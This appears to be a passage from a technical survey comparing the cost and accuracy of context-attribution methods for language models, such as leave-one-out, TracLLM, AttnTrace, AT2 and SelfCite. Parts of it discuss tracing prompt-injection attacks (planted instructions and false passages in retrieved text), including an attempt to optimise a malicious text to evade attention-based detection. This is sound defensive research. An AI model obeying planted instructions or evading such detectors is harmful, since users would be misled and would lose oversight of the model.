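Scoring a thousand sentences by leave-one-out takes about a thousand times as much computation as running the model over the prompt once. A forward pass takes roughly 2P operations per token in a model with P parameters, because each parameter is used in one multiplication and one addition. Liu and colleagues use this rule to compare the shortcuts in AttriBoT, their approximation of leave-one-out.

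Suppose the model has 70 billion parameters and the context has 1,000 sentences of 25 tokens each, or 25,000 tokens. One full pass takes 2 × 70 billion × 25,000 = 3.5 × 10^15 operations. Each leave-one-out run omits one sentence, so 1,000 of them take as much computation as 999 full passes. This excludes the run on the full prompt, which the model already did when it generated the response. A random mask keeps about half of the text, so 64 masks take as much computation as 32 full passes. The times below assume four A100 GPUs working at half their rated speed.

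| Method | Operations | Full passes | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One forward pass | 3.5 × 10^15 | 1 | 6 seconds |
| Gradient | 0.7 to 1.1 × 10^16 | 2 to 3 | 11 to 17 seconds |
| 64 random masks | 1.1 × 10^17 | 32 | 3 minutes |
| Leave-one-out | 3.5 × 10^18 | 999 | 93 minutes |

A gradient takes about twice the computation of a forward pass alone, because carrying the derivative back through the layers takes about as much again. It takes about three times as much if the software also computes parameter derivatives, which are needed for training but not for attribution.

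The backward pass also needs the intermediate results of the forward pass, so the GPUs have to store them. In a model with the dimensions of Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80 layers and represents each token by 8,192 numbers, storing just one vector per token and layer takes 33 gigabytes at 25,000 tokens. The full set of intermediate results is several times larger. The GPUs can instead store only those vectors and recompute the rest during the backward pass, which adds about one forward pass of computation.

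The number of operations in leave-one-out grows with the square of the context length, because a longer context needs more runs and makes each run longer. It takes 3.5 × 10^16 operations for 100 sentences and 3.5 × 10^20 for 10,000. With a fixed number of random masks, the number of operations grows only in proportion to the length.

The 2P rule leaves out the comparisons that attention makes in every layer between each token and all earlier tokens, because they involve no parameters. For a text of L tokens, they take about 2 × L² × 8,192 × 80 operations in the Llama model. At 25,000 tokens this is 8 × 10^14 operations, which adds 23% to the computation for a pass. At about 107,000 tokens, or 4,300 sentences, the comparisons take as much computation as the rest of the pass. Beyond that length, the computation for leave-one-out grows more like the cube of the context length than the square.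 The increase is smaller for random masks, because halving the text cuts the attention term to a quarter.

### Reusing the unchanged part of the prompt

About half of the computation in leave-one-out is redundant. The model's internal vectors for a token depend only on that token and the ones before it, so deleting sentence 600 doesn't change the vectors for the first 599 sentences. In every attention layer, later tokens use two vectors from each earlier token, its key and its value. AttriBoT stores these keys and values during the run on the full prompt. To score sentence 600, it loads the stored keys and values for the first 599 sentences and runs the model only on the sentences after 600, the question and the response.

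Deleting the first sentence still requires nearly a full pass, while deleting the last requires almost nothing. In total the model processes

(d − 1) + (d − 2) + … + 1 + 0 = d(d − 1)/2

sentences instead of d(d − 1), so the cost falls from 999 passes to about 500. The scores stay the same apart from rounding error. Liu and colleagues measured a speed-up of 1.6 rather than 2. The formula ignores the question and the response, which the model has to process every time, and GPUs also tend to work less efficiently on short pieces of text.

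This shortcut barely helps with random masks. If a mask removes each sentence with probability ½, on average only one sentence comes before the first gap, and the model has to process everything after that gap again. Sharing computation between masks also saves little, because nearly all of 64 random masks have diverged after the first dozen of the 1,000 sentences. Drawing masks in groups with the same first half would allow more reuse, but the early sentences would then appear in fewer different combinations, and the regression would estimate their weights less precisely.

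### Scoring paragraphs first and using smaller models

AttriBoT can also score whole paragraphs first, by deleting one at a time. It then joins the few highest-scoring paragraphs into a short context and runs leave-one-out on their sentences. This relies on a paragraph's score closely matching the sum of its sentences' scores (the correlation is 0.97 on HotpotQA).

Another option is to run the deletions on a proxy, a smaller model used in place of the one being explained. The large model writes the response, and the proxy computes the probability of that response with and without each sentence. The proxy needn't be able to write the response itself. Liu and colleagues compared the sentence scores of smaller Llama models with those of Llama 3.1 70B on HotpotQA. The correlation was 0.94 for a proxy with 8 billion parameters and 0.88 for one with 1 billion.

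In proxy pruning, the proxy model scores all the sentences. The large model then rescores the highest-scoring sentences in a context that contains only those sentences.

The table gives AttriBoT's compute formulas and their values in the example. P′ is the number of parameters in the proxy, T is the number of tokens per sentence, and H is the number of sentences per paragraph, here 10. β and α are the shares of paragraphs or sentences kept for the second stage, here 5%.

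| Method | Operations | Full passes of the 70B model | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 2PTd(d − 1) | 999 | 1 |
| Stored keys and values | PTd(d − 1) | 500 | 2 |
| Paragraphs first | 2PTd((β² + 1/H)d − β − 1) | 101 | 9.8 |
| 8B proxy | 2P′Td(d − 1) | 114 | 8.8 |
| 1B proxy | 2P′Td(d − 1) | 14 | 70 |
| 8B proxy, then the 70B model | 2PTd((α² + P′/P)d − α − P′/P) | 117 | 8.6 |

The second stage takes very little computation. When AttriBoT scores paragraphs first, deleting the 100 paragraphs takes 99 of the 101 passes, and rescoring the 50 remaining sentences takes about two and a half. Rescoring with the 70B model after the 8B proxy takes the same two and a half passes, so there is little reason to skip it when the large model's probabilities are available.

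Combining the methods multiplies their reductions in compute. Using the 1B proxy throughout, scoring paragraphs first, and storing keys and values would take about three quarters of the compute of one pass of the 70B model, roughly 1,300 times less than plain leave-one-out.

### What the speed-up loses

Liu and colleagues measured a combined speed-up of more than 300-fold on question answering. This is lower than 1,300 partly because HotpotQA has only about four sentences per paragraph, so scoring paragraphs first saves less. At this speed, computing the scores took about a thirtieth as long as generating the response, so exact leave-one-out must have taken around ten times as long as generation.

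They also report that a 300-fold speed-up lowers average precision by only 10%, measured against human annotations. The fast methods match those annotations better than they match the 70B model's own scores, so the 10% figure is reliable for finding relevant evidence quickly, but the loss is likely to be greater when the goal is to learn what the large model used.

Proxies fail predictably when the two models learned different facts in training. If the 70B model learned a fact that the 1B model didn't, deleting the sentence that states this fact will hurt the small model much more than the large one. The proxy's score then overstates the sentence's influence on the large model. A correlation of 0.88 leaves room for many such errors, because the proxy's scores account for only 77% of the variance in the large model's scores. A few sentences with very large effects can also produce a high correlation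 even if the proxy ranks the others mostly wrong.

A proxy only needs the text of the response, so an open model can score a response from a proprietary one. The proxy should come from the same family if possible. When Liu and colleagues used Mistral 7B or Qwen 2.5 7B as a proxy for Llama 70B, the approximation was still useful but somewhat worse.

Pruning can remove important sentences. On HotpotQA, with about 41 sentences per question, the 8B model's top ten included 85% of the sentences that were highly contributive for the 70B model. The second stage can't recover the other 15%. Pruning can also change the scores of the remaining sentences, because the second stage scores them without most of the original text. If a fact appears twice and only one copy is kept, that copy's score may jump from near zero to a large value.

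If neither copy scores high in the first stage, both are dropped. Liu and colleagues advise removing duplicates before scoring. Scoring paragraphs first helps when both copies are in the same paragraph, since deleting that paragraph removes both, but it doesn't help when they are in different search results.

All of these tests used fairly short contexts, because the researchers needed exact leave-one-out scores for comparison. They cut Wikipedia articles to ten paragraphs and excluded scientific papers with 60 or more. The longest contexts, from QASPER, averaged 4,116 tokens, about a sixth the length of the example here. The arithmetic applies to longer texts, but the researchers didn't test whether proxies and paragraph scores remain as accurate there.

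### TracLLM's search by halving

Scoring paragraphs first uses only two levels, so most of the cost lies in the first. TracLLM uses many levels and starts with very large groups. The user sets K, the number of units to find, which is 5 in most of the experiments. With 1,000 sentences and K = 5, the search proceeds as follows:

1. Halve the context repeatedly until there are more than K groups, which gives eight groups of 125 sentences.
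2. Score each group as if it were a single unit, for example with Shapley values.
3. Keep the five groups with the highest scores and discard the others.
4. Halve each remaining group, which gives ten groups of 62 or 63 sentences, and score these in a context that contains only them.
5. Continue until each of the five remaining groups is a single sentence. This takes eight rounds of scoring.

From the second round on, each round handles half as much text as the one before. With Shapley values from 20 random orders, the first round takes about 71 full passes, the second 57, the third 28, and all eight together about 180. A longer context adds rounds, but these work on very little text, so the total stays near 180 passes however many sentences there are. Estimating Shapley values for all 1,000 sentences directly, also from 20 orders, would take about 10,000 passes.

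TracLLM modifies the Shapley value by averaging only the largest 20% of the changes that each group causes. In the joint case, where the two sentences about the footbridge's opening date produce the answer only together, each has a Shapley value of 3, but the average of its largest changes is 6. The important sentences stand out more, though the scores no longer add up to the total effect. Irrelevant groups also get positive scores, because the top fifth of pure noise averages 1.4 standard deviations above zero. This is acceptable in a search, where only the order of the scores matters. On one dataset with five false passages per question, averaging only the largest changes raised precision from 0.78 to 0.90.

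The full method runs the search once with Shapley values, once with leave-one-out, and once with each group scored alone. Each unit then gets the highest of its three scores.

*TracLLM* also reports running times for its two planted-text attacks. A MuSiQue document has about 110 passages and five copies of the false instruction, while a Natural Questions (NQ) prompt has 50 passages, up to five of which are false.

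| Method | MuSiQue, precision | MuSiQue, seconds | NQ, precision | NQ, seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 0.06 | 9 | 0.11 | 2 |
| Each passage scored alone | 0.94 | 4 | 0.87 | 2 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.17 | 192 | 0.24 | 33 |
| Shapley values, 5 or 10 orders | 0.68 | 456 | 0.82 | 152 |
| ContextCite, 500 masks | 0.72 | 411 | 0.83 | 180 |
| TracLLM | 0.94 | 404 | 0.89 | 144 |

TracLLM was slower than leave-one-out on all six datasets in the comparison. Leave-one-out takes about one pass per passage, or about 110 passes on MuSiQue, where TracLLM's time corresponds to about 235. The gap was smaller on NarrativeQA, which has about 184 passages: TracLLM took 645 seconds and leave-one-out took 464. If TracLLM's time stays equivalent to about 200 to 250 passes, it should become faster than leave-one-out somewhere above 200 units and take about a quarter of the time at 1,000.

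TracLLM compares more favourably with Shapley values. Increasing the number of orders to 20 brought the precision of plain Shapley values to 0.95 on MuSiQue, but the computation took 1,876 seconds. TracLLM was almost as precise in less than a quarter of that time. On a synthetic text of 40,000 words, plain Shapley values took 18 times as long as TracLLM, though this estimate comes from a single example.

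ContextCite and the Shapley estimates in the table used settings that made them about as slow as TracLLM. With its default of 64 masks instead of 500, ContextCite would take about an eighth of the time, but so few masks would rarely remove all five copies of an instruction at once. The gradient is about as precise as guessing, perhaps partly because a plain gradient misses duplicated evidence.

Scoring each passage alone matched TracLLM's precision on MuSiQue in about a hundredth of the time. TracLLM's extra computation helps in other cases. With one planted instruction per document, it found 93% of the malicious passages, while scoring passages alone found 84%. When two planted texts produced the wrong answer only in combination, TracLLM found 95% and scoring alone found 14%. The last test used GPT-4o-mini and compared the wording of newly generated answers, so the search also works without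 access to probabilities.

The search always finds the whole set of texts behind an answer in two simple cases, provided that nothing else affects the answer, K is at least as large as the set, and the Shapley values are exact. In the joint case, the model gives the answer only if all texts in the set are present. In the duplicate case, it gives the answer whenever at least one of them is present. The guarantee doesn't cover a group whose sentences have opposite effects, which may cancel out and lead the search to discard the group, as can happen in MExGen.

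The user also has to guess K, the number of units to report. With K set to five, TracLLM returns five units even if the model used none of them, and it can miss part of the evidence if there are more than five. The user can delete the five units, check whether the answer changes, and search again if it doesn't. With ten planted copies of an instruction, this took 2.1 searches on average and found 80% of the malicious passages. For a summary that draws a little from each of forty sentences, there is no clear point at which to stop.

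### Narrowing the text before fitting a surrogate

A proxy can also narrow the context for a LIME-style method. *Focus-LIME* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses two stages to score single words in documents of several thousand words, where a regression has thousands of weights to estimate.

The first stage runs LIME on the paragraphs, using a proxy model that takes less compute, and keeps those with the highest scores. It splits these into sentences, runs LIME again, and continues until the remaining text is short enough. The second stage runs the large model on random variants of the full prompt. Each word in the remaining text is removed with probability ½, and all other words stay in place. A weighted linear regression on the results gives the word scores.

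Focus-LIME keeps the other words in the prompt, whereas AttriBoT's pruning deletes the sentences it rules out. In Focus-LIME, the large model always receives nearly the whole document, so the scores describe small changes to the original prompt rather than to a much shorter one.

The researchers tested the method on yes/no questions about contracts (CUAD) and scientific papers (Qasper), with GPT-4o and DeepSeek V3 as the large models and Qwen models as proxies. The table shows how much the probability of the original answer fell on average after they deleted the 10, 50 or 100 highest-scoring words, with Qwen3-30B-A3B as the proxy.

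| Large model and dataset | 10 words | 50 words | 100 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, CUAD | 0.221 | 0.452 | 0.753 |
| DeepSeek V3, CUAD | 0.164 | 0.546 | 0.775 |
| GPT-4o, Qasper | 0.102 | 0.356 | 0.408 |
| DeepSeek V3, Qasper | 0.074 | 0.265 | 0.375 |

The results were almost the same when the large model did its own narrowing. For example, GPT-4o on CUAD got 0.761 that way and 0.753 with the proxy. The proxy therefore seems good enough for finding the right part of the document.

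Both baselines, ordinary LIME on all the words with 1,000 masks and LIME on the proxy alone with 10,000 masks, scored exactly zero in every test. Liu, Yu and colleagues attribute this to "attribution dilution", meaning that too few samples are spread over too many words. But deleting half the words of a contract at random also makes it almost unreadable, and more samples can't fix that. The same proxy worked well when it scored paragraphs and sentences, so the proxy-only result doesn't show that proxies give poor explanations.

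The evidence would be much stronger with a comparison to deleting random words from the selected passages. Deleting any 100 words from the clause that answers the question might change the answer just as much. In that case, the effect would come mostly from the first stage and very little from the word scores. The method does find the right region. When it returned twice as many words as lawyers had marked as evidence in CUAD, it covered 91% of the marked words.

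In a further test on film reviews, narrowing the set of words that could be removed improved the deletion results by 11.4% on average. However, the researchers compared the full set with the best set found while narrowing, and because the narrowing started from the full set, the best set could hardly do worse.

*Focus-LIME* reports neither running times nor the number of queries, so its savings can only be estimated. By the earlier estimate of 2k ln d masks for k important sentences among d candidates, narrowing 1,000 sentences to 50 cuts the number of masks by a little over 40%. But each run now processes almost the full text instead of half of it, which takes nearly twice as much compute, so the total stays about the same. Reusing stored keys and values can reduce it, because the text before the first candidate sentence is the same in every run. Narrowing probably improves accuracy more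 than speed, since the other 950 sentences no longer add noise to the regression.

### Estimating all deletions from random derivatives

These shortcuts all rely on patterns researchers observed in data, so none comes with a bound on its error for an arbitrary prompt. Liaw and colleagues prove such a bound under an assumption about how smoothly the model responds as parts of the prompt fade out. Their method's number of model calls depends on the error the user accepts, not on the number of tokens.

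They first let a token be partly present. In every attention layer, they multiply the attention that a token receives by its mask entry, a number between 0 and 1, and then rescale the weights so that they again add up to one. At 0, no other token can use it. If F(v) is the log-probability of the response under such a mask, the leave-one-out score of a sentence is a Taylor series in the derivatives of F with respect to the sentence's own mask entry:

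score(si) = F′ − ½ F″ + ⅙ F‴ − …

with all derivatives taken at the full prompt. (The paper writes its masks the other way round, with 1 for a removed token.) An ordinary gradient gives the first term for every sentence at once. The later terms correct the error that the gradient makes when it extrapolates all the way to removal.

The second derivatives form a table H with one row and one column per sentence, and we need only its diagonal. Computing the full table for 1,000 sentences would take far too much computation. But we can differentiate the gradient once more along a chosen direction g, which gives the product Hg without computing the table. Suppose there are two sentences and the rows of H are (2, 1) and (1, 0).

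- For g = (1, 1), the product Hg is (3, 1). Multiplying each entry by the matching entry of g gives (3, 1).
- For g = (1, −1), the product is (1, 1), and the same multiplication gives (1, −1).

The average of the two results is (2, 0), which is the diagonal of H. The off-diagonal entry appears once with each sign and cancels. With many sentences, we draw g at random and the cancellation is only approximate, but every draw improves the estimates for all sentences at once. Liaw and colleagues treat higher derivatives the same way, but with complex random numbers, because the unwanted higher-order terms don't cancel with real ones.

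The assumption, called stability, limits how large these terms can be. Let T(r) contain all the Taylor coefficients of order r, including those for joint effects of several sentences, and let its size be the square root of the sum of their squares. Stability means that

size of T(r) ≤ α(B) / B^r for every order r and every B > 0

The proof of accuracy uses only B = 4, so the bound on each order is a quarter of the bound on the one before. Stopping after N orders leaves an error of at most α(4) / (3 × 4^N). Stability also limits the total noise over all sentences, so only a few sentences can have very noisy estimates. The algorithm uses the random draws to identify those sentences, then deletes them one at a time to get their exact scores.

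For a maximum error of ε × α(4) and a fixed chance of failure, the number of calls is of order

√(log(1/ε)) / ε

or the number of tokens, if that is smaller. An earlier technique for tracing predictions to training data, adapted to this problem, would need a number of order log(n)/ε² for n tokens, apart from smaller factors. The gain comes from applying the random derivatives to the gradient instead of to F itself, which leaves less to chance.

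Liaw and colleagues also prove that any algorithm that gets its information only through calls of this kind needs, in the worst case, as many calls as their method, up to a constant factor. Their proof uses functions with only second-order terms, for which the task is to find the diagonal of a table from products such as Hg. The result doesn't rule out faster methods that use the model's internal structure, and real prompts may be easier than the worst case because few of their sentences matter.

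The guarantee is still weak in practice. With the constants in the proof, keeping the error within α(4)/16 with a 5% chance of failure takes about 14,800 calls, so for 1,000 sentences, deleting each one in turn would take fewer calls. The error can also be large in absolute terms. Stability requires α(4) to be at least four times the size of the gradient, so if one sentence has a first-order effect of 5 nats, this error could exceed 1.2 nats.

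Each call also takes more compute than a forward pass. Computing the gradient roughly doubles the compute, using complex numbers doubles it again, and keeping four orders multiplies it by about four, so one call takes roughly as much compute as 16 forward passes.

The assumption is least plausible for the sentence that matters most. In the earlier example, the probability of a confident answer follows 1 / (1 + e^(4 − 10w)) as one sentence fades in. The Taylor series of the answer's log-probability around the full prompt converges only for changes in w smaller than about 0.68. Removing the sentence changes w by 1, so adding more terms makes the estimate worse. Liaw and colleagues avoid this problem in their experiment by deleting the most influential piece of text directly.

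That experiment is very small, and they describe it as a proof of concept. They gave Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct twelve short news items and asked what colour a new ceramic coating turns when heated, which only the seventh item answers. They scored that item exactly and used eight random draws to estimate the effects of the other eleven, repeating this 128 times. They measured the shrinking Taylor terms mentioned earlier over four orders. They also found that their estimates varied less than those of the earlier technique with the same number of draws.

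However, the eleven items were all irrelevant to the question, so strong joint effects were unlikely. The claim that the number of calls doesn't depend on length also requires α(4) to stay the same as a context grows, which one prompt with twelve items can't show. Deleting the twelve items one at a time would have taken twelve passes, compared with about 130 for the eight draws by the rough count above. If eight draws were also enough for 1,000 sentences, the method would need about an eighth as many passes as leave-one-out.

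### The costs side by side

The table compares the methods for a 70-billion-parameter model and 1,000 sentences, leaving out the attention term. The counts for TracLLM, Focus-LIME and the random derivatives are rough estimates. "Probabilities" means the user can obtain the probability of a given response.

| Method | Full passes | Access to the model | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 999 | Probabilities | No other sentence repeats the same information |
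| Leave-one-out with stored keys and values | 500 | Probabilities, and control over how the model runs | The same |
| Paragraphs first, 5 of 100 kept | 101 | Probabilities | Influential sentences are in paragraphs with high scores |
| 1B proxy | 14 | Only the text of the response, plus an open model | The small model depends on the same sentences as the large one |
| 1B proxy, paragraphs first, stored keys and values | 0.7 | The same | Both of the above |
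| ContextCite, 64 masks | 32 | Probabilities | Few sentences matter, and their effects add up |
| Shapley values, 20 orders | 10,000 | Probabilities | 20 orders are enough to average out chance |
| TracLLM, K = 5 | 200 to 250 | Probabilities or generated text | At most five units matter, and their groups stand out |
| Focus-LIME, 64 masks over 50 sentences | 62, plus the proxy's runs | Probabilities, plus an open model | The proxy finds the right part of the text |
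| Gradient | 2 to 3 | Full internals | The response changes at a constant rate up to full removal |
| Random derivatives, 8 draws | 130 | Full internals | Higher-order effects shrink quickly |

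## Can the scores be predicted without running the ablations?

ContextCite fits a new surrogate to every prompt, so checking 10,000 answers with 32 masks each takes 320,000 runs of the model. An alternative is to run ablations once, on a set of training prompts, and learn to predict their results from quantities that take little computation to obtain. Scoring a new prompt then takes at most about one forward pass. Machine learning researchers call this amortisation, because the initial computation is spread over all later prompts.

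### Learning which attention heads to use

Attention weights are an obvious candidate, because the model computes them anyway. Each transformer layer contains several attention heads, which each compute their own set of weights. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers with 32 heads each, or 1,024 in total. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, introduced a method called AT2 that learns one coefficient per head. The score of a sentence is

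score(si) = Σ θh × ah(si)

where the sum runs over all heads. Here ah(si) is the attention from the response to si in head h, added up over the sentence's tokens and averaged over the response's tokens, and θh is the head's coefficient.

Suppose a model has only two heads. The first puts a weight of 0.30 on s2, which contains the date in the footbridge answer, and 0.02 on s4, which is about the Saturday market. The second puts 0.05 on s2 and 0.40 on s4. Averaging the heads gives 0.175 for s2 and 0.21 for s4, so the irrelevant sentence ranks first. If the first head has a coefficient of 0.9 and the second 0.1, s2 scores 0.275 and s4 scores 0.058.

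AT2 finds the coefficients as follows:

1. Collect 2,000 example prompts and generate a response to each.
2. For each example, draw 32 random masks that keep each unit with probability ½, and measure the log-odds of a response sentence under each mask. Units are removed by switching off all attention to them.
3. For each mask, add up the predicted scores of the units it keeps.
4. Adjust the coefficients until these sums correlate as strongly as possible with the measured log-odds.

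Correlation ignores scale, so AT2's scores can rank sentences but can't be read as changes in log-odds. In ContextCite, a score of 2 means that the sentence adds 2 to the log-odds.

In one example, Phi-3.5-mini reads a report of an American football game in which a kicker scores field goals of 27, 21 and 25 yards, and answers that the shortest was 21 yards. One head in layer 19 attends strongly to exactly those three distances, while two others attend to unrelated words. Average attention gives its highest score to a seemingly arbitrary token, whereas AT2 gives high scores to the relevant tokens, much as a surrogate fitted to 256 masks does.

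Training takes about 64,000 forward passes, as many as ContextCite needs to score 2,000 prompts with 32 masks each, or 250 prompts with 256 masks each. After that, scoring a prompt takes less than half as long as one forward pass. That time includes recomputing the attention weights, which fast implementations of attention don't store.

### How close AT2 comes to ablation

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested AT2 on Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini, with 400 examples each from CNN DailyMail, HotpotQA, Natural Questions and MS MARCO. They measured the drop in log-probability after removing the top five units, and the linear datamodeling score (LDS), which measures how well the scores predict the effects of random deletions. AT2 consistently did better than average attention and the gradient norm. ContextCite's method needed at least 32 masks per prompt to perform about as well as AT2.

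AT2 and ContextCite both have an advantage on the LDS because they learn from random masks. But AT2 was tested on new prompts, so its coefficients must capture something general about how each model uses its context.

The coefficients also carried over to other tasks. Those learned from Dolly 15k, a general collection of instructions, worked about as well as those learned from the task being tested. They also worked for sentences, although training used single tokens as units. However, all of these tasks involve summarising a text or answering questions from one, so the coefficients were transferred between fairly similar tasks.

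AT2 also improved answers on HotpotQA when the model answered again from only the highest-scoring passages. The improvement was larger than with a surrogate fitted to 32 masks, but AT2's coefficients were trained on HotpotQA, which gave it an advantage.

Because AT2 adds up separate scores, it can't represent interactions between sentences. Attention also reflects all the tokens the model might output next, not only the one it does output. If a model gives "cat" a probability of 0.5 and "dog" 0.4, it probably attends to text relevant to both. In the footbridge example, s3 could therefore get a high score for suggesting 1982, even though it made the "1974" answer less likely.

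### AttnTrace: attention without fitting

*AttnTrace* uses attention too, but doesn't learn from ablations. It starts from the average over all heads and corrects two problems.

The first problem is noise within a passage. Attention tends to concentrate on a few tokens, often punctuation marks, where the model may collect information about the whole sentence. Averaging the attention weights of all the tokens dilutes this signal, so AttnTrace averages only the five highest.

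The second problem is that passages with the same effect split the attention between them. Each head's attention weights add up to one, so if a head gives m tokens the same weight, none can get more than 1/m of its attention. AttnTrace therefore averages the scores over 30 random samples, each containing 40% of the passages. If five copies of an instruction split a fixed amount of attention equally, each gets 20% of it in the full context. In the samples that include a given copy, that copy gets about 46% on average, because fewer of the others are present.

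The averaging also adds some noise. AttnTrace divides each passage's total by 30, even though the passage appears in only about 12 samples, give or take 2.7, so chance alone can change a score by a fifth. Dividing by the number of appearances would avoid this.

The table compares precision, the share of the five reported passages that were malicious, and running time on Llama-3.1-8B. Each range covers three datasets.

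| Method | Planted instructions, precision | Seconds | False passages, precision | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attention | 0.72–0.81 | 2–3 | 0.75–0.87 | 1 |
| AT2 | 0.86–0.95 | 3–4 | 0.60–0.66 | 1–2 |
| AttnTrace | 0.96–0.99 | 19–44 | 0.89–0.96 | 6–9 |
| Each passage scored alone | 0.94–0.98 | 4–5 | 0.74–0.87 | 2 |
| ContextCite, 500 masks | 0.72–0.90 | 362–648 | 0.74–0.83 | 102–180 |
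| TracLLM | 0.94–0.98 | 359–645 | 0.78–0.89 | 96–144 |

AttnTrace was the most precise method in both tests, though on planted instructions its lead over scoring each passage alone was very small. It was also about 15 times as fast as TracLLM, which searches by halving. AttnTrace's 30 samples contain as much text as 12 full prompts, so it takes roughly ten times as long as average attention.

AT2 beats average attention on planted instructions but does worse on false passages. *AttnTrace* suggests that the important heads may differ between tasks, which would limit how well the coefficients transfer between tasks. Passage length could also explain the worse result on false passages. AT2 adds up attention over a passage's tokens, which favours long passages, while the average-attention method divides by the number of tokens. This makes little difference for the planted instructions, where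 every passage has 100 words, but retrieved passages vary in length. Rerunning AT2 with its scores divided by length would show which explanation is right.

AttnTrace also finds texts that work only in combination. When two planted texts jointly produced the wrong answer, it found 98% of them in one test and 99% in another, while TracLLM found 98% and 91%. This is easier to explain for attention than for deletion, since a model can attend to both texts at once. But attention doesn't show whether the two texts are duplicates or depend on each other.

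AttnTrace also works with an open proxy model. With Llama-3.1-8B as the proxy, it found 92% of the instructions planted in prompts for GPT-5.

### Does attention show influence?

Researchers have long objected that attention weights may not reflect how much each part of the input influences the output. Cohen-Wang and colleagues recount two findings from 2019. Jain and Wallace found that attention correlates poorly with gradients, and that one can often change the weights without changing the output much. Serrano and Smith found that attention helps predict the effect of setting a weight to zero, but gradients predict it better.

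Attention weights are likely to differ from ablation scores, for two reasons. An attention weight is multiplied by the token's value vector, so a large weight on a vector close to zero has almost no effect. Information also moves between tokens as it passes through the layers. When the model writes "1974", it may be attending to the full stop after s2, or to a word in s3 whose vector already contains information about the date.

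Simple uses of attention predict ablation scores poorly. On WikiBio's short biographies, Rezaee and colleagues checked how often each method's top sentence was among the two that leave-one-out ranked highest. It was 76% of the time for LIME, 43% for attention in the last layer, and 12% for attention rollout, which traces attention through all the layers. With about 15 sentences in a prompt, 12% is close to guessing.

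AT2's results partly answer the objection, because they show that attention weights can predict the effects of removing text, at least on ordinary summaries and questions, if someone first uses ablations to find out which heads matter. The gradient norm predicted those effects less well than AT2, so disagreement with gradients is not strong evidence against attention. The results don't support reading importance directly from an average of the heads, which did quite poorly on Phi-3.5-mini.

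The evidence from AttnTrace is narrower but includes a direct causal check. Deleting the five highest-scoring passages cut the success rates of six types of planted instruction from 57–86% to 1–3%. AttnTrace also tried to optimise a malicious text to work while receiving little attention. The text still worked in at least 94% of cases, and its method ranked the text first every time it worked. This is reassuring, but it covers only one optimisation method and one planted text at the end of the prompt.

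### Predicting from text alone

Rezaee and colleagues built ESCI, a predictor for models that return only text. It uses two small neural networks that work on sentence embeddings.

The first is an energy-based model, which gives each pair of prompt and response a single number, the energy, that is low when the two fit together. It learns from 20,000 prompts and the target model's responses to them by comparing these real pairs with false ones. Some false pairs contain a response from a person or another model. Others combine part of one prompt with part of the response to a different prompt, so the network has to learn which sentences belong together.

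The second network, the interpreter, predicts which prompt sentences led to a chosen response sentence. Its training minimises

E(selected sentences, target) − E(remaining sentences, target) + a penalty for selecting many

where E is the energy. So the selected sentences should fit the target well, and the rest should fit it badly. This resembles the sufficiency and comprehensiveness tests, except that the energy model takes the place of the language model.

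Once trained, the interpreter needs one pass of a 181-million-parameter network per prompt and no calls to the target model. Training ESCI takes 20,000 calls, as many as the text-only version of LIME makes on 20 prompts at 1,000 calls each. ESCI's advantage is smaller over leave-one-out with ten sampled answers per version, which would take about 160 calls for a prompt of 15 sentences and so would reach 20,000 calls only after 125 such prompts.

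To test the explanations, the researchers ran the target model with only the selected sentences, then with only the others, and measured how much of the target sentence remained each time. The table gives the first score minus the second for Llama-3.1-8B on WikiBio; higher is better.

| How survival was measured | ESCI | Text-only LIME | Matching words | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New text entails the old sentence | 0.108 | 0.131 | 0.060 | −0.244 |
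| Similarity of embeddings | 0.023 | 0.301 | 0.240 | −0.107 |
| Log-probability of the old sentence | 0.124 | 0.421 | 0.725 | −0.180 |

ESCI clearly beats random choice, but LIME does better on all three measures. On two of them, ESCI is also far behind a program that looks for similar wording in the prompt and the response. Rezaee and colleagues treat entailment as the most reliable measure because the other two reward copied wording. That is reasonable if the question is whether the substance survives. But most contributive methods are meant to explain log-probability, and ESCI does much worse than LIME on that measure.

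The results for a second model, Gemma-2-9B, add little independent support. For each of ESCI, LIME, word matching and Gemini's ratings, the two survival figures on the entailment measure are exactly 0.180 and 0.060 higher, respectively, than for Llama. Separate measurements would be very unlikely to produce the same differences to three decimal places.

Rezaee and colleagues describe their approach as "observational attribution rather than causal modeling". Suppose the biographies nearly always list both a birthplace in France and the nationality "French". We can't tell from ordinary responses which fact led the model to write "French", because it had both. Cutting up the pairs afterwards doesn't help, because the model had the full prompt when it wrote the response. The training procedure can also occasionally send shortened prompts to the target model, which would provide some causal evidence,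 but the researchers consider this step optional on their benchmarks.

### Training a model to cite what it used

The predictor can also be the language model itself. Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, use ablations to train a model to write better citations after each statement. For a statement r and a set E of cited sentences, the reward is

reward(E) = log p(r | E alone) − log p(r | C without E)

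It is high if the cited sentences are enough to produce the statement and the rest of the context is not. Computing it takes two forward passes.

In the duplicate case, where either of two sentences gives the footbridge's opening date, citing only one gets no reward, because the other still produces the answer. Citing both gets a reward of 3.9. The rewards are the same in the joint case, where the answer needs both sentences, so the reward is higher for complete citations in both cases.

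It also favours long citations, because when the entire context is cited, removing the citation leaves the model nothing to base the statement on. Chuang and colleagues therefore exclude citations longer than 384 tokens, unless they are a single sentence.

They started with LongCite-8B, a version of Llama-3.1-8B already trained to cite. For each statement, they sampled ten possible citations and kept the one with the highest reward. Using 2,000 documents with questions, they then trained the model to prefer these citations to its original ones. The trained model writes improved citations without ablations. The table gives the citation F1, which combines precision and recall, averaged over five datasets.

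| Method | Citation F1 | Ablation runs for a new answer |
|---|---|---|
| ContextCite, 32 masks | 64.3 | 32 |
| ContextCite, 256 masks | 68.9 | 256 |
| Llama trained on ContextCite's citations | 65.7 | None |
| LongCite-8B | 73.8 | None |
| LongCite-8B, best of ten | 77.5 | Up to 20 per statement |
| LongCite-8B after preference training | 77.9 | None |
| The same, then best of ten | 79.1 | Up to 20 per statement |

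The preference training keeps the full benefit of choosing among ten citations. The third row is also a direct example of predicting ablation results. A model trained on 11,000 examples with citations from ContextCite does about as well as ContextCite with 32 masks, but its answers became less accurate, scoring 64.6 instead of 71.7. Unlike AT2 and ESCI, this approach changes the model it is supposed to explain.

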